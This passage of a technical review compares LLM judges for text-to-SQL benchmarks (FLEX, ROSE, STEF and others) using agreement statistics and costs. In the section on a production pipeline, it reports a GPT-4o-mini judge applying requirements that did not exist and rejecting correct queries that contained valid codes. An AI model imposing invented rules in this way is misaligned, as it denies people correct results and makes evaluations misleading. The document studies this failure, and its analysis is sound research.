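Both prompts also contain the question, the schema, BIRD's hint and the two queries. With GPT-4o as the judge, FLEX reached a kappa of 0.87. Removing parts of the prompt lowered it:

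| Change to the prompts | Kappa |
|---|---|
| None | 0.87 |
| Show the results in both prompts | 0.81 |
| Remove the question | 0.80 |
| Remove the hint | 0.79 |
| Remove the list of criteria | 0.74 |
| Remove the gold query and its result | 0.29 |

The judge depended far more on the gold query than on the question. Without the gold query, it became very lenient. The published accuracy and kappa imply that it accepted 148 of the 200 predictions, compared with 96 for the experts.

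Even the full version often accepted queries with hidden errors. It disagreed with the experts on 13 predictions, and the published figures imply that 12 of these were wrong acceptances and one was a wrong rejection. It therefore missed 11 or 12 of the 21 wrong queries that execution accuracy had let through. One of them was the query that groups an administrator's schools by name, which GPT-4o labelled appropriate.

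Another of these misses was the `COUNT(*)` query about charter schools that the experts had wrongly rejected. GPT-4o correctly accepted it, but Kim and colleagues counted its verdict as an error.

### Do the leaderboards rise?

Kim and colleagues then used FLEX to rescore 50 published sets of predictions, 30 on Spider and 20 on BIRD. Scores rose by an average of 2.6 points on both benchmarks, and systems moved by about two places in the rankings. On BIRD, SuperSQL went from third to first as its score rose from 57.37% to 64.08%. On Spider, DIN-SQL rose seven places to second.

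Fine-tuned systems gained little, which fits the earlier finding that models trained on a benchmark learn its annotators' habits. For one model, DeepSeek-Coder-7B, the fine-tuned version leads the version without fine-tuning on Spider by 16.5 points on execution accuracy but only 6.4 on FLEX.

The average rise may owe something to the judge's leniency. The experts' own verdicts point the other way for the two systems they examined. TA-ACL and SuperSQL pass execution accuracy on about 56.5% of BIRD's questions. If the experts' error rates apply to the whole set, the share of correct predictions is

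$$0.565 \times 0.79 + 0.435 \times 0.17 \approx 0.52$$

FLEX gives the two systems an average of 62%. The experts' figure is based on only 200 predictions and could be off by five or six points, but it would still be below 62%. The comparison between fine-tuned and other systems is more reliable than the absolute scores if the judge overrates both groups by about the same amount.

### ROSE and its 585 predictions

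The second study, *ROSE*, has a larger and more recent sample. Five graduate students who work on text-to-SQL judged predictions from seven systems, with two students judging each prediction. The final set contains only the 585 predictions on which both students agreed, 322 from BIRD and 263 from Spider.

The study also introduces a judge, likewise called ROSE, which gives the gold query a smaller role. Kim and colleagues' judge sees the gold query from the start, so a wrong gold query can mislead it. ROSE works in two stages:

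1. **The Prover.** If the predicted query returns a different result from the gold query, a language model decides whether it answers the question. The model sees the database and the predicted result but not the gold query. If it rejects the prediction, the score is 0.
2. **The Refuter.** If the Prover accepts the prediction, a second call to the model compares it with the gold query and looks for strong grounds to overturn the verdict. A mere difference from the gold query is not enough, because the gold query may be wrong or the question ambiguous.

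If the two results match, ROSE skips the Prover, and the Refuter checks whether the match is a coincidence.

The table compares the metrics on the 585 predictions. All the LLM judges use OpenAI's o3. The experts considered 426 of the predictions correct. The error counts are calculated from the study's reported accuracy, F1 and kappa.

| Metric | Kappa | Wrong queries accepted | Correct queries rejected |
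|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.005 | 0 | 422 |
| ETM | 0.07 | 0 | 377 |
| LLM-SQL-Solver | 0.12 | 0 | 339 |
| Execution accuracy | 0.26 | 3 | 255 |
| FLEX | 0.57 | 4 | 119 |
| ROSE, Prover only | 0.61 | 59 | 26 |
| ROSE | 0.80 | 9 | 39 |

ETM, which compares the queries' syntax trees, does badly here because it tests whether a query is equivalent to the gold query, while the experts judged whether it answered the question. The Prover alone is too lenient rather than too strict, and accepts 59 wrong queries. With the Refuter added, it avoids most of these errors but rejects 13 more correct queries.

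The Refuter also labels some gold queries as wrong and some questions as ambiguous. With o3, a manual check confirmed 84% of the 51 labels for wrong gold queries and 91% of the 57 for ambiguous questions. With DeepSeek-R1, the check confirmed 62% and 52%.

### Why execution accuracy scores 0.62 and 0.26

Part of the difference comes from the share of predictions in each sample that pass. Half of the predictions in Kim and colleagues' sample return the gold result, by design, compared with only 174 of 585 (30%) in the ROSE sample. The systems in the ROSE sample normally do much better than that, so the sample must contain an unusually large share of failed predictions. Most of execution accuracy's errors in this study occur on those predictions.

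Reweighting the ROSE sample so that half its predictions pass raises execution accuracy's kappa from 0.26 to 0.36. Kappa also varies by benchmark, from only 0.11 on the Spider part to 0.44 on the BIRD part before reweighting. Reweighting the BIRD part in the same way raises its kappa to about 0.50, much closer to 0.62.

The rest of the gap reflects how the experts judged the predictions:

| | Kim and colleagues, BIRD | *ROSE*, BIRD part | *ROSE*, all |
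|---|---|---|---|
| Passing predictions that experts call wrong | 21% | 2% | 2% |
| Failing predictions that experts call correct | 17% | 48% | 62% |

The result in the second row is probably due partly to newer systems. As systems improve, they make fewer real mistakes but still fail questions whose gold query is wrong, so errors in the benchmark cause a growing share of their failures.

The first row suggests that the two groups of experts had different standards. Kim and colleagues' experts rejected queries that would fail if the data changed, while the ROSE experts often accepted them. For example, one BIRD question asks how many accounts have running contracts. One prediction counts loans instead, which gives the same number only if no account has more than one. The ROSE experts accepted it, but the ROSE judge did not. About half of the judge's 29 disagreements with the experts on BIRD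 were of this kind. The experts could also see the gold query and whether the results matched, which may have made them more willing to trust a match.

Removing disputed predictions probably does not explain the lower kappa, since the clear cases that remain are usually easier for any metric. It may make ROSE's 0.80 higher than it would be on all predictions. Kim and colleagues kept their disputed cases and settled them by discussion.

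### GPT-5 and the widening gap

*ROSE* also rescored 19 systems on BIRD's Mini-Dev set. The table shows some of the results in per cent.

| System | Type | Execution accuracy | ROSE | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | general model alone | 41.22 | 50.61 | 9.4 |
| GPT-4 | general model alone | 48.98 | 66.53 | 17.6 |
| GPT-4o | general model alone | 52.20 | 71.37 | 19.2 |
| GPT-5 | general model alone | 55.74 | 88.93 | 33.2 |
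| CSC-SQL | fine-tuned | 71.52 | 78.27 | 6.8 |
| CHESS | fine-tuned | 59.28 | 62.24 | 3.0 |
| CodeS | fine-tuned | 50.77 | 49.01 | −1.8 |

CSC-SQL scores almost 16 points higher than GPT-5 on execution accuracy but more than 10 points lower on ROSE. From GPT-4 to GPT-5, execution accuracy rises by only 7 points while ROSE rises by 22, so a reader of the official scores would miss most of the improvement.

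The study examined disagreements between the two metrics in four systems and found that wrong gold queries and ambiguous questions accounted for more than half of them. Fine-tuned systems have smaller gaps because most of them trained on BIRD questions. OmniSQL, which trained mainly on a separate synthetic dataset, has a gap of 10.6 points.

The trend is less clear for systems that use a general model in several steps. The gap is 20.1 points for DeepSeek-Chat alone and 11.7 for RSL-SQL, which uses DeepSeek-Chat. The extra steps may bring the output closer to BIRD's reference answers. GPT-5's gap is so large partly because it ran without such steps.

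GPT-5's score of 88.93% also calls for some caution. To reach it, ROSE must have accepted at least three quarters of the GPT-5 queries that failed on execution accuracy. The experts accepted 48% of the failed BIRD queries in their sample, which included none from GPT-5. The judge, o3, is also four months older than GPT-5. In an experiment without gold queries, *What Predicts Correctness in Text-to-SQL?* (2026) found that GPT-4o-mini had a smaller advantage as a judge when it assessed the stronger GPT-4.1-mini, and concluded that a judge should be at least as strong as the system it judges. GPT-5's real score is probably well above 56%, but it is uncertain how far above.

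### How the judges would treat the five predictions

A model judge may not follow its instructions, so these are the verdicts that the prompts call for on the original People table.

| | FLEX | ROSE |
|---|---|---|
| P1: `NOT age < 34` | accept | accept |
| P2: `age > 34` | reject | reject |
| P3: `age >= 30` | reject | reject |
| P4: adds the age column | probably accept | unclear |
| P5: adds DISTINCT | probably accept | accept |

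Most people who know SQL would decide similarly. For P4, Kim and colleagues' prompt allows extra columns if they suit the question. ROSE's prompt rules out extraneous content, but a judge might consider age relevant to a question about people aged 34 or over.

Some of ROSE's other instructions are conventions that users might not share. For example, the prompt has the judge read "after 2012" as including 2012. A person who means 2013 onwards would disagree with the judge even if it followed the prompt perfectly.

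### Tests by other teams

The people who build a judge usually also supply the human verdicts used to test it. The three experts in Kim and colleagues' study also co-wrote the paper. *AgentNLQ* (2026) reports at least 97% agreement between its judge and its team's reviewers on 235 BIRD questions. Its counts give a kappa of about 0.96, higher than the agreement among Kim and colleagues' experts before they discussed their verdicts. But the AgentNLQ reviewers were checking the judge's existing verdicts, and people who see a verdict first are more likely to agree with it.

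*ROSE* reports a lower kappa for FLEX than the original 0.87: 0.57 with o3, 0.44 with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 0.29 with DeepSeek-R1. Most of the variation between models comes from Spider. On the BIRD part, all three models gave between 0.54 and 0.58. These results show that the 0.87 doesn't carry over to other data, but not that it was wrong, because the test was run by a competitor on a sample with many failed predictions and a different standard of correctness. ROSE's own kappa also depends on the model, falling from 0.80 with o3 to 0.70 with Gemini and 0.64 with DeepSeek-R1.

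Teams with other aims have tested LLM-SQL-Solver. *The Stochastic Shift* ran it on only about 50 queries that call a language model. The "Miniature & Mull" prompt caught every flawed query but rejected about a third of the correct ones. The "Explain & Compare" prompt accepted more correct queries but missed some flawed ones. Giving the judge the real results did not reliably help. In one case, the real data had no duplicates, so the judge accepted a query that wrongly removed them.

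Zeng and colleagues added "Miniature & Mull" to their own judge, along with a step that rewrites subqueries as joins. These changes made the judge better at recognising equivalent queries but worse at catching non-equivalent ones. It accepted 95% of 80 equivalent pairs, up from 61%, and rejected 84% of 80 non-equivalent pairs, down from 90%.

### Judging without a gold query

The questions people ask a text-to-SQL system at work have no gold query. The drop from 0.87 to 0.29 in Kim and colleagues' experiment suggests that a judge will be less reliable without one. *Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (2026) supports this with tests on answers about solar cells, some of which a system had computed with SQL. Without a reference answer, the main judge accepted 46.6% of the wrong SQL-based answers, or 26.0% when it also saw the query and its results.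 Given the correct answer, it accepted 0.8%.

A stronger judge can do much better on a simpler task. Liu, Wu and Fang (2026), in *Auditing and Repairing LLM-as-Judge Failures in a Production Text-to-SQL Pipeline*, checked an LLM judge already in use on questions about a table of telecom customers. Its input was the question, the schema, the query and the first ten rows of the result. Two of the researchers judged two samples of queries, one drawn mainly from those the judge had flagged as wrong and one at random.

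| Judge | Kappa, mostly flagged queries (234) | Kappa, random queries (200) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, the existing judge | 0.04 | 0.42 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.63 | 0.67 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.72 | 0.94 |

Kappa again depends heavily on the sample. The flagged queries are a particularly unfair test of GPT-4o-mini, since they were selected using its own doubtful verdicts. The random sample is a better guide to everyday use, and the two best judges came close to the human verdicts on it. However, the questions concerned a single table, and the queries had already passed a filter that required several models to agree on the answer. Questions that need several joins would probably be harder.

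GPT-4o-mini's main error was applying requirements that did not exist. The customers' income grades include the valid codes "E" and "z". When these appeared in a result, GPT-4o-mini often treated only A to D as valid and rejected the query for including the others. Hiding the result rows reduced the share of correct queries it rejected from 77% to 7%, but raised the share of wrong queries it accepted from 14% to 60%.

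Combining judges helped only if all of them were good. When a query failed only if both GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.4-mini rejected it, kappa was 0.57, lower than the 0.63 for GPT-5.4-mini alone. The two disagreed on 154 queries, and GPT-5.4-mini was right about 142 of them. When the three stronger judges were used and a person settled their disagreements, kappa was 0.79 on the 90% of queries where the judges were unanimous. Most of that gain comes from leaving out the hardest queries. When a majority of the three decided every case, kappa was 0.73, about the same as for Qwen alone.

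A judge that does not rely on the gold query can also check it for errors. Liu and colleagues ran the four judges on BIRD's gold queries for 106 questions about a bank, and at least one judge flagged 65 of the queries. The researchers found that 27 of these were wrong, 16 belonged to ambiguous questions and 22 were false alarms. An outside annotator confirmed 23 of the 27 errors. These counts exclude any errors that all four judges missed.

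When a question has no single correct query, the result can depend on whether the judge scores queries or compares them directly. *Schema-Free Text-to-SQL* (2026) compared its system's queries with human-written ones from BEAVER, a benchmark built on company databases. For open-ended questions, a model judge gave the system's queries an average of 9.00 out of 10 and the human-written ones 8.85, yet the human-written query won 61.1% of direct comparisons on such questions. Where people had a clear preference, the model judge agreed with them in 83% of cases.

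Companies can also adopt a judge without knowing how well it agrees with people. *Agent-Agnostic Evaluation of SQL Accuracy in Production Text-to-SQL Systems* (Arif and Singh, 2026) describes a judge called STEF that needs no gold query, schema or database. It awards up to 5 points for the conditions in the query and up to 5 for its overall meaning, converts the total to a percentage and lowers it if the model's confidence is low. The prompt includes an instruction to assume that every table and column exists. `SELECT full_name FROM People WHERE age >= 34` could score 100, although the People table has no `full_name` column and the query would fail. Arif and Singh report average scores of 82 to 91 for three systems, but no figures for agreement with human verdicts.

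Monitoring only a system's overall accuracy may not require judging each query. *An Efficient and Effective Evaluator for Text2SQL Models* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) estimates accuracy on a new set of questions from how the system's outputs differ from its training material. A company can use this estimate to detect a drop in quality, but not to check whether a particular answer is right.

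### Cost and changing verdicts

Judging a benchmark with a language model is inexpensive. Kim and colleagues paid about $6 to judge all 1,534 questions in BIRD's development set with GPT-4o, which took less than 20 minutes. ROSE with o3 costs 0.7 cents per prediction, or about $11 for the same set. It takes 22 seconds per prediction without parallel processing, compared with 1.2 seconds for execution accuracy. Reinforcement learning may require a million judgments, which would cost about $7,000 with ROSE. Smaller judges can be far cheaper. Liu and colleagues estimate $0.10 per 1,000 questions for Qwen on their own hardware, compared with $30 for Claude Opus 4.7.

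Keeping scores comparable over time is harder. A model can give different verdicts on the same pair of queries, so Zeng and colleagues run their judge three times, or up to five if the verdicts differ, and take a majority vote. A company can also change or withdraw a model. Liu and colleagues could specify a dated version of OpenAI's models but not of Anthropic's, so someone who repeats their test may use a different judge under the same name.

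*ROSE* labels every score with the judge model's name and release month to allow for planned changes of judge. A new model replaces the old one only if it does better on all four measures of agreement with the 585 expert verdicts. Old scores keep their original label, so comparing an old system with a new one under the same judge requires scoring the old system's predictions again.
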